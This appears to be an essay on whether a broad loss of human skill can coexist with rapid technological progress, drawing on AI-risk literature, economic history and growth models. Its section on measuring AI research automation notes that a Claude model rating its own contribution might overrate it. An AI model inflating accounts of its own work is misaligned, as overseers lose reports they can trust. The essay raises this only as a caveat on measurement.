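# Whether human enfeeblement can coexist with rapid technological progress

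## Technological progress and human competence as two separate quantities

Human enfeeblement is a broad loss of knowledge and skill that might follow if people hand more and more of their work to machines. The worry is older than computers, though the name comes from recent writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Skilled people have so far done the inventing, so we would expect invention to slow as their skill declines. But machines may take over the inventing too. Could devices then improve every year while people became less and less able to build, mend or understand them, and if so, for how long?

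E. M. Forster imagined such a society in his 1909 short story "The Machine Stops". People live underground, each in a single room, and one worldwide Machine brings them food, air, music and conversation at the press of a button. The Machine improves for a long time, and the people who tend it grow more efficient each year but understand less of it, because each knows only his own part. The computer scientist Stuart Russell retells the story in *Human Compatible* (2019) and highlights the next stage, when ritual replaces engineering knowledge. The ritual cannot keep the machinery from wearing out, and eventually the Machine stops and the people inside it die.

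A page later, Russell describes a different outcome. He writes that if people no longer have a practical reason to learn how their civilization works, they will end up like the humans in the film *WALL-E*, who live on a cruise ship that machines operate and whose voyage never ends. In Forster's story the machines fail after people lose their skills, but on Russell's ship they keep running. Fiction cannot settle which is the better forecast, but the two stories show that knowing how a society's people are doing is not enough to know how its technology is doing.

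### The terms

The technological frontier is the best methods and devices that exist anywhere at a given time, regardless of who or what understands them. A drug that a machine designed and no chemist can explain therefore belongs to the frontier as much as aspirin does. Stagnation is a long period in which the frontier advances slowly or not at all. A society could stagnate while living very comfortably.

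Competence is harder to define because it depends on whether people are assessed with or without the machine. Suppose a radiologist finds 80 of every 100 tumours by eye and 90 with software. Ten years later, with better software and less practice, she finds 70 by eye and 97 with software. Her unaided competence has fallen by 10 tumours per 100, while her assisted performance has risen by 7. The numbers are invented, but such a change is plausible, and an honest observer could report either that AI had made her better at her job or that it had made her worse.

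Deskilling is the loss of particular skills, or the failure to acquire them, because a machine or a new division of work has made them unnecessary. It is common and often harmless. Few people can shoe a horse, and a farmer who never learned to plough with oxen may know how to service a tractor. Enfeeblement is a broad decline in competence that leaves a society unable to run, repair or judge the systems it depends on. Judging a system means telling whether it is working and whether it is doing something worth doing. A lot of deskilling can happen without enfeeblement, provided that people learn new skills that cover the same systems.

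Disempowerment, finally, is the loss of human influence over what happens, and it can occur without enfeeblement. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes an economy of autonomous corporations that mine, manufacture and trade with one another and need no people. Humans in that economy would have nothing to bargain with, even if they were all as skilled as today's engineers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) similarly lists enfeeblement separately from concentrated power and mass unemployment. Enfeeblement without disempowerment is also conceivable. An heir who cannot read a balance sheet may still control the family shipping company, but it is much less clear whether a whole society could stay in that position for long.

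### Four combinations

Since the frontier can advance or stall while competence rises or falls, there are four cases.

| | Competence rising | Competence falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontier advancing** | The United States, 1900–1950: electric power and antibiotics arrived while secondary schooling spread | Forster's society while the Machine still improves; on a small scale, ships' officers since satellite positioning, with better fixes and less practice with the sextant |
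| **Frontier stalled** | Sweden around 1700: the clergy taught much of the population to read, while farming methods changed little | Forster's society once the repairs begin to fail; in one region, Britain after Roman rule, where wheel-made pottery and building in mortared stone largely disappeared |

The examples in the table vary in strength. Rich countries have spent much of the modern era in the upper left cell, which is probably why people tend to treat progress and competence as one thing. The upper right cell has only fictional examples at the scale of a whole society. The sextant shows deskilling in a single trade, and an officer who lost the skill of using it may have gained others. Post-Roman Britain is only a regional example, because the technological frontier is measured worldwide and Kent's loss of the potter's wheel did not push it back.

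Forster's society appears twice because its position changes over time. For generations the Machine improves while the people become less competent, and then the society moves into the cell below. A large part of the question is whether every society in the upper right cell must follow, or whether some could stay there.

### What different authors mean by enfeeblement

The main statements of the idea share a name and a mood but differ in what they claim people would lose.

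Critch and Krueger's report studies how AI could lead to human extinction. Its "Tier 1" risks are events in which someone deploys an AI technology that humanity cannot stop and that is at odds with human survival. "Tier 2" consists of social conditions that make such events more likely. One of these is human enfeeblement ("Type 2c"), in which people become physically or mentally weaker as a result of assistance or interference from AI systems. This definition is broad, but it does not mention dependence. The danger is that individuals and institutions with impaired judgment would mishandle the hazardous technologies that earlier generations left to them, which could happen whether technology was advancing rapidly or not at all.

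Critch and Krueger connect this weakness to four of their five kinds of Tier 1 event: uncoordinated development, failure to see how powerful a system is, failure to see that it is misaligned, and accidental release. They leave out the fifth, deliberate deployment, but the weakness seems relevant there too. In one of their examples of deliberate deployment, developers fall for morally confusing arguments, and a population with weaker judgment would presumably fall for them more often.

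Russell uses enfeeblement to mean the loss of the know-how that keeps civilization going, and he argues that we should expect it. More than a hundred billion people have lived, and by his rough estimate they have spent a trillion person-years learning and teaching, or about ten years each. Until now, civilization could continue only if each generation relearned this knowledge, because books can store it but only people could apply it. Machines can also apply it, so once they can run things by themselves, the practical reason for learning disappears. Russell calls the result a tragedy of the commons, in which choices that are sensible for each person add up to a loss for everyone. Years of hard study look pointless to any one student if a machine already has the skill, and if all students reason this way, humanity loses its autonomy.

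Russell also holds that the process would be very hard to reverse. The knowledge would still exist, and a machine that can run a power grid could presumably teach someone the parts of the job that can be put into words. It might not be able to teach tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that cannot be fully written down and that people learn by working beside someone who has it. But the argument depends much more on people lacking a reason to learn than on knowledge being lost, so it gets weaker to the extent that people study things for pleasure, pride or caution.

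It is not clear that well-behaved machines would help prevent enfeeblement. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) says that well-designed systems might decline to do everything and insist that people exert themselves. But he adds that exertion is tiring, so people may choose to build systems that are a little more helpful.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), like Russell, start with know-how that erodes as people delegate important functions to machines. Their definition of enfeeblement also includes humanity losing the ability to govern itself and becoming completely dependent on machines. They explain the cause differently from Russell. As the world speeds up, organizations cede control to AI systems to keep pace, and workers displaced by machines struggle to re-enter their industries, which leaves people with few incentives to gain knowledge. Hendrycks and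 Mazeika consider this bad in itself, at least on an "objective list" theory of welfare, which holds that certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy them.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) links enfeeblement to fast progress most closely. Just before discussing enfeeblement, it describes a hypothetical AI that does world-class AI research, copied ten thousand times and running at a hundred times human speed, which might fit decades of progress into a few months. The paper then argues that problems may become so complex and quick that the only feasible response is to rely on AI even more. Together, these points describe a loop in which progress drives delegation, delegation erodes know-how, and people who know less have to delegate more. On this account, rapid progress coexists with enfeeblement and helps to cause it. However,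 the account depends heavily on the thought experiment's supposition that machines could carry the research forward without competent people.

If enfeeblement by definition includes losing self-government, then an enfeebled society cannot steer its technology, and no evidence could show otherwise. It is better to leave that question to evidence, so the definition given earlier stays close to Russell's, with its stress on running, repairing and judging, and treats influence over events separately, as disempowerment. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (Rousse, 2026) offers a different reading, which places the real loss in people's capacity to care.

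### Whose competence

"People can do less" is ambiguous, and the answer depends on which meaning is intended. It may refer to the average person. Hardly anyone who owns a telephone could repair one, let alone make one, yet telephones keep improving. Such ignorance is a normal result of specialization and does not by itself hinder progress.

Human competence may instead refer to upper-tail skill, the knowledge of the small group of people who invent, repair and improve technology. This can move independently of the average. A country could raise its literacy and numeracy every year while its last few hundred specialists in some essential process retired without successors. General tests of ability, like those Critch and Krueger want societies to keep running, might never detect the change. It is just as possible for most people's skills to decline while a small group remains excellent. By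 the definition above, such a society would not be fully enfeebled, since someone could still run and repair things, but it would depend on very few people.

Institutions are a third possibility, which Critch and Krueger name alongside individuals. A ministry that hands all its engineering to contractors may lose the ability to tell a good bridge design from a bad one, even though every engineer it used to employ is working somewhere else and is as able as before. In that case, the organization can no longer bring the right people into a decision and act on what they say.

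### What "coexist" could mean

In the weakest sense, that of logical possibility, enfeeblement can coexist with rapid technological progress, because nothing in the definitions prevents the frontier from advancing while competence falls. This does not tell us much, since very unlikely things are also logically possible, such as a ship sailing for a century without maintenance.

A more useful sense is coexistence for some decades. If a country stopped training engineers tomorrow, those who had just qualified at 25 could still work until they retired at 65, and for much of those forty years the country's technology might look healthy. Coexistence over such a period requires fairly little of the machines, because people with the old skills are still there to catch mistakes. These people could also teach, so the loss is easier to reverse during this period than later.

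It is far harder for enfeeblement and rapid technological progress to coexist indefinitely than for a limited time. Once the last trained people are gone, machines must do everything those people did, including inventing, repairing and noticing when something has gone wrong. Thirty years of rapid progress would be weak evidence that machines could do all of this.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes two bad futures that could include an enfeebled society. Critch and Krueger mention both to exclude them from the scope of their report. In "permanent stagnation," civilization never reaches technological maturity, roughly the most capable technology that anyone could feasibly build. In "flawed realization," it reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismal and cannot be fixed. An enfeebled society would be a case of permanent stagnation if its technological progress stopped for good. It would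 be a case of flawed realization if its machines kept improving until maturity and its condition was as bad as Russell fears.

### How the loss might show

A decline in competence could show up as slower technological progress than a competent population would have made. Technology might still advance faster than it does today.

Enfeeblement could also appear as fragility. The machines work well, perhaps better every year, until one fails or conditions change and nobody can fix the problem, as happens at the end of Forster's story.

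Enfeeblement could also appear as an inability to redirect technology, that is, to deliberately change what is developed, how fast and for what purpose. Technology may advance quickly and work well while people have no means of choosing its direction.

A society could suffer from any or all of these, and some would be harder to detect than others. A slowdown should eventually show up in figures for productivity or invention. Fragility can stay hidden until something breaks. An inability to redirect might go unnoticed even longer, because people would discover it only when they tried to change course.

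## Earlier periods in which technology advanced while many people lost skills

In some earlier periods, technology advanced while a growing share of people did work that required little skill. These cases are milder than the enfeeblement of a whole society during rapid technological progress, of which history has no example, but we can still ask what kept the technology improving.

### Adam Smith's warning

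In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), the Scottish economist Adam Smith gave an early account of how technology could advance while many people lost skills. In Book I, he credits the division of labour, in which each person does one small part of a job, with the greatest improvement in what labour can produce and with most of the skill and judgment that people bring to their work. In Book V, on the duties of government, he treats the same practice as a danger.

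Smith argues that people's ordinary work forms their minds. A man who spends his life on one or two simple operations rarely has to invent a way around a difficulty, so he loses the habit of trying. Smith expects him to become "as stupid and ignorant as it is possible for a human creature to become". The two books are compatible because the worker becomes very good at his own operation and bad at nearly everything else, including judging the interests of his country. Smith thought this would happen to the labouring poor in every "improved" society unless the government took pains to prevent it.

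Adam Smith's comparison of commercial societies with those of hunters and shepherds helps explain how a society could keep improving while average understanding falls. Among hunters and shepherds, each man does many kinds of work, so everyone has a fair amount of knowledge and ingenuity but hardly anyone has a great deal. In a commercial society, each job is monotonous, but there are a vast number of different jobs, and the few people with the leisure to study and compare them develop an unusually sharp and wide understanding. Smith thought, however, that these few might contribute little to good government or general happiness unless they happened to hold the right positions.

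Smith's remedy was cheap parish schools, where children would learn to read, write and keep accounts before they started work, with some geometry and mechanics instead of a little Latin. He noted that such schools had taught almost all the common people of Scotland to read. He wanted the public to pay only part of the schoolmaster's wage, because he thought a master with a guaranteed income would soon neglect his job. *Adam Smith on public provision of education* stresses how sceptical he was of public provision in general.

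Smith's account is a theory supported by some observation, but he had no figures for anyone's skill. Economic historians have since tried to produce such figures.

### English occupations from 1550 to 1850

Occupations give a finer measure of skill in this period than literacy, which used to be the best-known measure but does not distinguish a farmhand who can read from a professor. De Pleijt and Weisdorf (2015), in *Human Capital Formation from Occupations*, collected the job titles of more than 30,000 men from the registers of 26 English parishes. Clergy noted these titles at marriages, burials and the baptisms of children, and De Pleijt and Weisdorf counted each man once, at his earliest recorded job.

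They then sorted the titles with HISCLASS, a scheme that ranks historical jobs as unskilled, lower-skilled, medium-skilled or higher-skilled. Its rankings come from a dictionary of occupations that the US Employment Service began in the 1930s. The dictionary scores each job on the reasoning, language and mathematics it requires and on how long it takes to learn.

By this measure, unskilled men made up about 20% of the sample in the late sixteenth century and 39% in the early nineteenth. Nearly all of the change occurred among manual workers, whose unskilled share rose from 24% to 42%. The mix of skills in office and sales work changed little.

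The registers have a serious flaw, however. Clergy recorded a job for only 13% of the men in the first fifty years and for 69% in the last fifty. If they recorded the respectable trades first and added the labourers later, the workforce would appear to lose skill even if its skills had not changed. De Pleijt and Weisdorf dealt with this by taking eight parishes and keeping only the years in which at least 95% of the men had a recorded job. In this sample they still found a loss of skill of about 22 percentage points, but roughly three-quarters of it now came before 1700, before the steam engine and the cotton mill. They warn that this timing could reflect which parishes kept good records in which years.

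National sources suggest that the loss came later. The same classification gives an unskilled share of 29% in a table of English society from 1688, 31% in data from about 1710, and 42% in the 1841 census. The timing is therefore unsettled, but in both sets of figures, English men's work did not become more skilled on average while England's technology was changing fastest.

It is less clear that the new machines caused the rise in unskilled work. Between the late sixteenth century and the early nineteenth, a man's chance of having an unskilled job rose by about 30 percentage points in farming parishes and 13 in parishes dominated by shops and handicrafts. In industrial parishes it rose by only 5, which is not statistically significant. In Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, the share of men in unskilled jobs went from 11% around 1725 to 10% around 1812, although in neighbouring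 Cheshire it doubled from 17% to 34%.

Much of the loss came from changes in farming. In Gainsborough, a Lincolnshire market town, smallholders almost disappeared between 1600 and 1750 as farms grew larger, leaving more large farmers and more hired labourers. The evidence from Banbury, in Oxfordshire, fits better with machines displacing craftsmen. Between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, weavers there fell from 9.2% of the workforce to 5.9% and smiths from 4.8% to 2.8%, while factory hands appeared in the registers.

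Job titles also indicate the skill a job requires, which may differ from what the worker can do. A labourer who could read and mend a clock would count as unskilled. Titles can also overstate skill. A seventeenth-century tailor made whole garments to order, but a man with the same title in 1840 might have sewn one seam all day in a sweatshop. HISCLASS cannot detect that loss of skill, and these registers leave out women's work altogether.

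### The people who built the machines

While many men moved into simpler work, a smaller group of highly skilled workers became more important. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that industrialization depended on "high-quality workmen" such as instrument makers, turners and millwrights, who could build the new machines and keep them working. An inventor with a good drawing still needed someone who could cut the gears accurately.

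Evidence from Banbury gives some support to Mokyr's argument. De Pleijt and Weisdorf found that carpenters, joiners, turners and wrights grew from 11% to 14% of the town's manufacturing workers between the early eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. By the end of that period, new trades such as watchmaker and engine operator made up nearly another 3%. This is modest growth in a single town, but Karine van der Beek also found that apprenticeships in such trades became more common in eighteenth-century England. Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer likewise trace France's industrialization to a small, highly knowledgeable elite rather than to rising skill in the average worker.

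Shares may even understate how much skill was available. In the Lancashire records, 40% of 15,486 men were classed as medium-skilled around 1725 and 38% of 79,233 men around 1812, so their number rose from about 6,200 to about 30,100 even as their share fell slightly. Some of that increase may reflect fuller records, and not every medium-skilled man could build a spinning machine. Still, invention probably depends more on the number of capable people, and how easily they can meet, than on their share of the population. A growing country can gain skilled mechanics while its average worker becomes less skilled.

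This evidence does not prove that the skilled minority caused the progress. Industry also attracts and trains mechanics, so their numbers would have risen somewhat even if cheap coal or high wages had been the real cause. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that technology kept advancing while ordinary workers lost skills, and that people who could build and repair the new machines were present throughout.

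### The twentieth century and the dispute over deskilling

The economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz argue that the move from artisans' workshops to factories reduced the need for skilled workers, which is the pattern Banbury seems to follow. But they are better known for work on the twentieth-century United States, where technology advanced and schooling expanded together. New methods could make educated workers more useful, and so give families and governments a reason to pay for education.

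The American record is strong evidence against any general law that better technology makes people less capable. It is weaker evidence that the danger has passed, because it comes from a period when it still took many people to design, run and maintain machines. Years of schooling are also an imperfect measure of how well people can run, repair and judge systems, since most people who finish secondary school have never repaired anything their town depends on. The record is close to what Smith hoped for, because schools made up for some of what work no longer taught, but it does not guarantee that people would keep paying for school if the jobs it leads to disappeared.

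In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the American Marxist writer Harry Braverman argued that owners and managers constantly try to remove skill from work because unskilled workers are cheaper and easier to control. His main example was scientific management, in which planners study a job, break it into simple steps and leave the worker only to carry them out. On this account, deskilling is partly a management decision, so the same machine might leave skill with the operator in one factory and remove it in another.

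Critics accepted that this happened but doubted that it was the general rule. Andrew Friedman pointed out in 1977 that employers sometimes do better by giving their core workers "responsible autonomy" and using their skill. The sociologist Duncan Gallie found that most non-manual and skilled manual workers believed their jobs had come to demand more skill, while most other manual workers thought the demands had stayed the same or fallen. This looks more like a widening skill gap between the two groups than a general decline in skill.

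Gallie's evidence has its own weakness, since it consists of workers' opinions about their jobs. These opinions do not show what the workers could do without machines. A clerk who moved from a ledger to a computer could honestly report that her work had become more demanding, even if she could no longer balance the books by hand.

### A wheel that improved without better understanding

In England, some people understood the machines even if most did not. In 2019, Maxime Derex and three co-authors tested whether technology could improve without anyone's understanding growing. They gave university students in France a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that could slide towards or away from the axle. The students tried to get the wheel down a sloping one-metre track as quickly as possible.

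The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia, which is its resistance to being turned, and on how high its centre of mass is at the start. Weights near the axle lower the moment of inertia, so the wheel spins up faster. Arranging the weights unevenly can also help, because a higher starting centre of mass gives the wheel a better initial push.

Students worked in chains of five, and each had five attempts. Everyone after the first saw the last two arrangements the previous student had tried, and their speeds. Students earned more when they or the next person in the chain did well, so they had a reason to hand on good designs. After their attempts, they predicted which wheel in each of ten pairs would win a race. Half the pairs tested their understanding of inertia and half tested their understanding of the centre of mass.

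In the 14 chains that passed on only designs and speeds, the wheels' average speed on the final attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour for the first student to 145.7 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. The descent shortened from about 29 seconds to 25. But the students' understanding did not improve. The average score was 4.60 out of 10 for the first student and 4.47 for the fifth.

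In another 14 chains, students could also write down a theory of how the wheel worked and pass it on. This did not noticeably speed up the improvement. Many of the theories covered only inertia or only the centre of mass, and students who inherited one of these scored better on the factor it covered but worse on the other, apparently because they tried a narrower range of wheels. Only 6 of the 56 students who inherited a theory received one that mentioned both factors.

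The finding has attracted criticism, some of it from researchers who repeated the experiment. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* describes how a rival group rebuilt the apparatus with a steel axle instead of a wooden one. They lengthened the tests to 24 questions each, removed the "no difference" answer, and added a control group who never handled the wheel. In their version, understanding did rise as the wheels got faster.

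The shorter test may explain part of the disagreement. The original estimate of the change in understanding from one student to the next ranged from a loss of 0.34 points to a gain of 0.25. A gain of 0.25 at each of the four handovers in a chain would add up to one point out of ten, so the experiment could have missed a modest improvement.

In *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations*, Osiurak and colleagues (2022) gave participants only partial or degraded information about what earlier participants had done, and the device still improved over the generations. This is some evidence against the idea that progress depends on faithful copying, and it fits their view that people reconstruct good designs by reasoning about them. The result is not decisive, because people can also recover a lost design by trial and error.

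The wheel experiment is a small part of a dispute about how humans came to have complex technology. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* describes one camp that credits social learning across generations, without explicit understanding of causes, and another that considers such understanding necessary. Derex and his co-authors claim that a device can improve without a matching gain in its makers' understanding. They still think reasoning helps. Their students placed the weights far more sensibly than they would have by chance, which they say sped up the improvement.

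Even if that claim is right, it falls short of showing that enfeeblement can coexist with technological progress, because the students' understanding stayed level. Their problem was also unusually easy. Only two factors mattered, a clock gave an accurate result within half a minute, and there was no penalty for a wheel that did not roll.

### When machines also do the minority's work

In all these cases, something made up for what ordinary people did not know. In Smith's account, a few people with wide knowledge filled the gap, and in industrial England, mechanics and instrument makers did. In the wheel experiment, students could select among trials, keeping a fast design and dropping a slow one without knowing why either behaved as it did. As long as such a substitute remains, the average person's skill can fall a long way without stopping progress.

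The English evidence cannot show what would happen if machines replaced the skilled minority as well, because this did not happen in England. Progress might continue if machines did all the work that skilled people had done. A machine that cuts gears accurately seems as good as a turner who does, but skilled people also noticed when a design was failing, chose which problems were worth solving and trained their successors. Machines would have to do these things too. AI systems already do some research work, but doing all of a job without help is much harder than doing part of it.

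Selection among trials requires little understanding, and machines can run far more trials than students can. But selection improves whatever the test rewards, and in the wheel experiment people who understood the physics had designed the test. Suppose that software designs bridge beams and keeps the ones that are cheapest and strongest in a simulation, but the simulation leaves out rust. After a million trials, the beams would score very well but would become dangerous after twenty years of use. An engineer who knew about rust could object at the start, but people who knew only the scores would see no problem until a bridge failed.

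This suggests that progress without human understanding is most plausible where results come quickly, are easy to measure and are hard to misread, as with the speed of a computer program. It is harder to sustain where the important results take decades or where people disagree about what counts as success. Machines might also learn to design good tests, but someone would then need a way to tell whether those tests were good.

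Societies may also differ in whether they could recover lost skills. England's mechanics lived among everyone else and took apprentices, so other people could still learn what they knew. When later industries needed more educated workers, there were people who could teach them. A society in which only machines had the knowledge would have neither human teachers nor, as Russell worries, a reason to learn.

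## Which human inputs technological progress still needs

If machines took over the skilled minority's work, they would need to be able to do every important part of it for technology to keep advancing. Economists can state this condition more precisely, starting from an equation for how new ideas arise.

### The growth of ideas

The economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a standard form of the equation:

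new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

Here Q is the existing stock of ideas, which stands for the technological frontier. R is research effort, and q is a constant that converts effort into ideas. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice the effort yields twice as many new ideas, and if it is below 1, researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) is the effect of past discoveries on new ones. When φ is positive, old ideas make new ones easier to find, as calculus did for physics. When it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and each new one takes more effort.

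Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and φ to −2, following earlier research. The stock of ideas then grows at a rate of q × R / Q³, so each time the stock doubles, it takes eight times the effort to keep it growing at the same percentage. To keep ideas growing by 1% a year, effort has to rise by 3% a year. If effort stays level, growth falls from 1% to 0.5% a year in about 33 years.

Progress would therefore slow even if nobody lost any skill, unless research effort kept growing. For technology to advance rapidly while people become less able, machines would have to make up for what people lose and also supply that growth.

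### Combining human skill and AI

To see where human competence enters, we can split research effort into H, the human skill that goes into research, and M, the AI input. A common way to combine them is:

R = [a × H^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a) × M^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the relative importance of human skill. The symbol σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace the other. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to:

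R = 1 / (0.5/H + 0.5/M)

This can be pictured as a project in which people spend six months working out what to calculate, and then machines spend six months calculating it. With H and M both at 1, the team finishes one project a year. If M rises to 100, the calculation takes less than two days, but the thinking still takes six months, so effort rises only from 1 to 1.98. If H then halves, the thinking takes a full year and effort falls to 0.995, slightly below its starting level despite the hundredfold improvement in the machines.

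If people and machines are perfect substitutes, effort is the weighted sum 0.5 × H + 0.5 × M. Raising M to 100 increases effort to 50.5, and then halving H reduces it only to 50.25. The table adds two intermediate cases, and every case in it uses equal weights and sets M at 100.

| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with H = 1 | Effort with H = 0.5 | Effort with H = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 0.995 | 0 |
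| 1 | 10 | 7.07 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.25 | 28.7 | 25 |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 50.25 | 50 |

With an elasticity of 1, research still stops if human skill disappears completely, but machines that improve fast enough can make up for a gradual decline. With an elasticity below 1, they cannot, because human skill limits total research effort. In the 0.5 case, effort can never exceed twice H, however good the machines become. So rapid progress can continue despite an ongoing loss of human skill only if AI can replace every human input that research requires.

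The H in this formula is upper-tail skill, so it need not fall when the average person's skill does.

A decline in H could be slow enough to miss. Suppose that AI is already so plentiful that only human skill limits research, that the elasticity is 0.5, and that the stock of ideas is growing by 1% a year. If H then falls by 1% a year, the growth of ideas drops below 0.3% a year after 50 years. The stock would be about 30% larger by then, but it could never rise more than 59% above its starting level. People living through this would still see new inventions every year, and it would be hard to name the year stagnation began.

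### The argument from weak links

The usual reason for expecting an elasticity below 1 is that production consists of many tasks, and a shortage in any one holds back the rest. A vaccine programme with a million promising molecules can test only as many as it has trials for. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. As Jones and Tonetti describe their model, such bottlenecks can restrain growth, but growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

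Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". In their model, if the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would equal only the output of the remaining task. They use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. At that value, if machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work that now accounts for a third of the economy, total output would rise by less than a fifth. Doing the same for software, about 2% of the US economy, would add less than 1%.

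Jones and Tonetti also use the model to estimate how much past growth depended on automating new tasks. They find that if American firms had stopped doing so in 1950, and machines had only kept improving at the tasks they already did, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. This estimate relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in which years, a step they call heroic. With an elasticity of 0.1, the loss would be 57%.

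The weak links in this model are tasks rather than people. Within any one task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Once a machine does a task more cheaply, people can lose their skill at it without reducing output, because the model assumes that no task ever goes back to people. Automation also helps with the remaining tasks, since people can concentrate on them. If eight members of a ten-person laboratory write code and two choose the experiments, a machine that writes the code frees all ten to choose experiments, though the eight who wrote code may not be good at it.

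The long-run result therefore depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do 5% of tasks, making machines infinitely productive at the other 95% multiplies output by about 3.6, assuming an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection. By the same logic, output per person would eventually shrink if people instead became worse at those tasks by 0.5% a year.

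If machines can do everything, growth explodes. If the share of tasks that need people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, growth depends on the strength of a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and part of that output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti measure this strength as Φ. If Φ is above 1, growth accelerates without limit. If it is below 1, the rising difficulty of finding ideas eventually outweighs the feedback, and growth settles at Φn/(1−Φ), where n is the population growth rate.

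Matching the model to American private business as a whole gives a Φ of 0.95, while assuming that all machines improve as fast as computers have gives 2.06. With a Φ of 0.95 and a population growing by 1% a year, economic growth approaches 19% a year extremely slowly. With the same Φ and a constant population, economic growth eventually falls to zero, so even in this case progress ultimately depends on population growth.

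In the private-business version of the model, growth over the next 75 years is nearly the same whether machines can eventually do all tasks, almost all, or only 97% of them. If the model is roughly right, growth could accelerate for two or three generations without people knowing whether it would continue if they lost their remaining skills.

Wages might protect those skills. In the simulations where people must always do some tasks, the share of income that goes to the owners of machines eventually falls to zero, and nearly all income goes to people who do what machines cannot. That would give people a strong reason to learn those skills. If machines can do everything, the incentive disappears, but progress no longer needs the skills. I find this only partly reassuring, because pay can rise too late, after the last good teachers have retired.

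### The case for full substitution

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI optimists' forecasts to weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, finds much of Jones's thinking sensible but expects earlier automation, with growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with almost 10% in Jones and Tonetti's computer-based version.

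Optimists can accept that research tasks are complements and still expect machines to replace people, because machines might do the scarce task too, even if badly. In the earlier two-stage project, H is 1, M is 100 and effort is 1.98. If the machines can also do the thinking, but only a tenth as well as they calculate, and half of them switch to it, they add 5 units of thinking to the 1 unit that people supply, and 50 units of calculation remain. Effort rises to 10.7. Halving H now lowers effort by only 7.5%, and removing people altogether lowers it by 15%.

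This arithmetic assumes that a lot of poor thinking adds up to some good thinking. That is plausible where a quick test can separate good results from bad, as in the wheel experiment, but less so where the hard part is choosing what to test. According to Jones (2026) in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that choice is the human contribution: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

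The elasticity of 0.3 describes tasks across the whole economy, so neither side can use it to settle this question. Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that research has the same weak links as everything else, because research in the model consumes ordinary output. Better evidence has to come from places where machines already do research.

### How much AI research machines now do

The most detailed figures come from companies that use AI to develop AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that tests of what a model can do are a poor substitute, because they may not reflect how much real work companies have automated. CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether an AI model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months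 later, but the test doesn't involve choosing what to study.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has since tried to measure automation directly with an index of how much of its research and development AI performs, introduced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction, while at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

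In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the measured work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. So people were still directing Claude closely for nearly two-thirds of the work.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July staff records, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the work, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that having AI judge AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method. If Claude overrates its own contribution, the total is too high, but this would explain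 the whole rise only if Claude overrated itself much more in August than in February.

Even a perfect index would not answer the main question. If tasks are complements, whether the figure is 26% or 90% matters less than which tasks remain and whether machines are getting better at them.

OpenAI concludes in *Research acceleration* (2026) that people remain a core part of its research. It estimates that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, succeeded at 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

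OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This suggests that agents already replace a good deal of human labour at the margin. But a team may not be able to give up the other 60%, since the last few people may be doing work that the agents cannot do.

In mathematics, software can check a formal proof line by line, so a result needs less human judgment than in most fields. In November 2026, thezvi's blog post *AI #196* reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. It also reported that Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to 76,000. A newsletter is weak evidence for so large a claim. But a proof of the original length would be a striking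 case of progress ahead of understanding, because reading it at two seconds a line, eight hours a day, would take more than three years. Someone would still have to confirm that the formal statement expressed the hypothesis.

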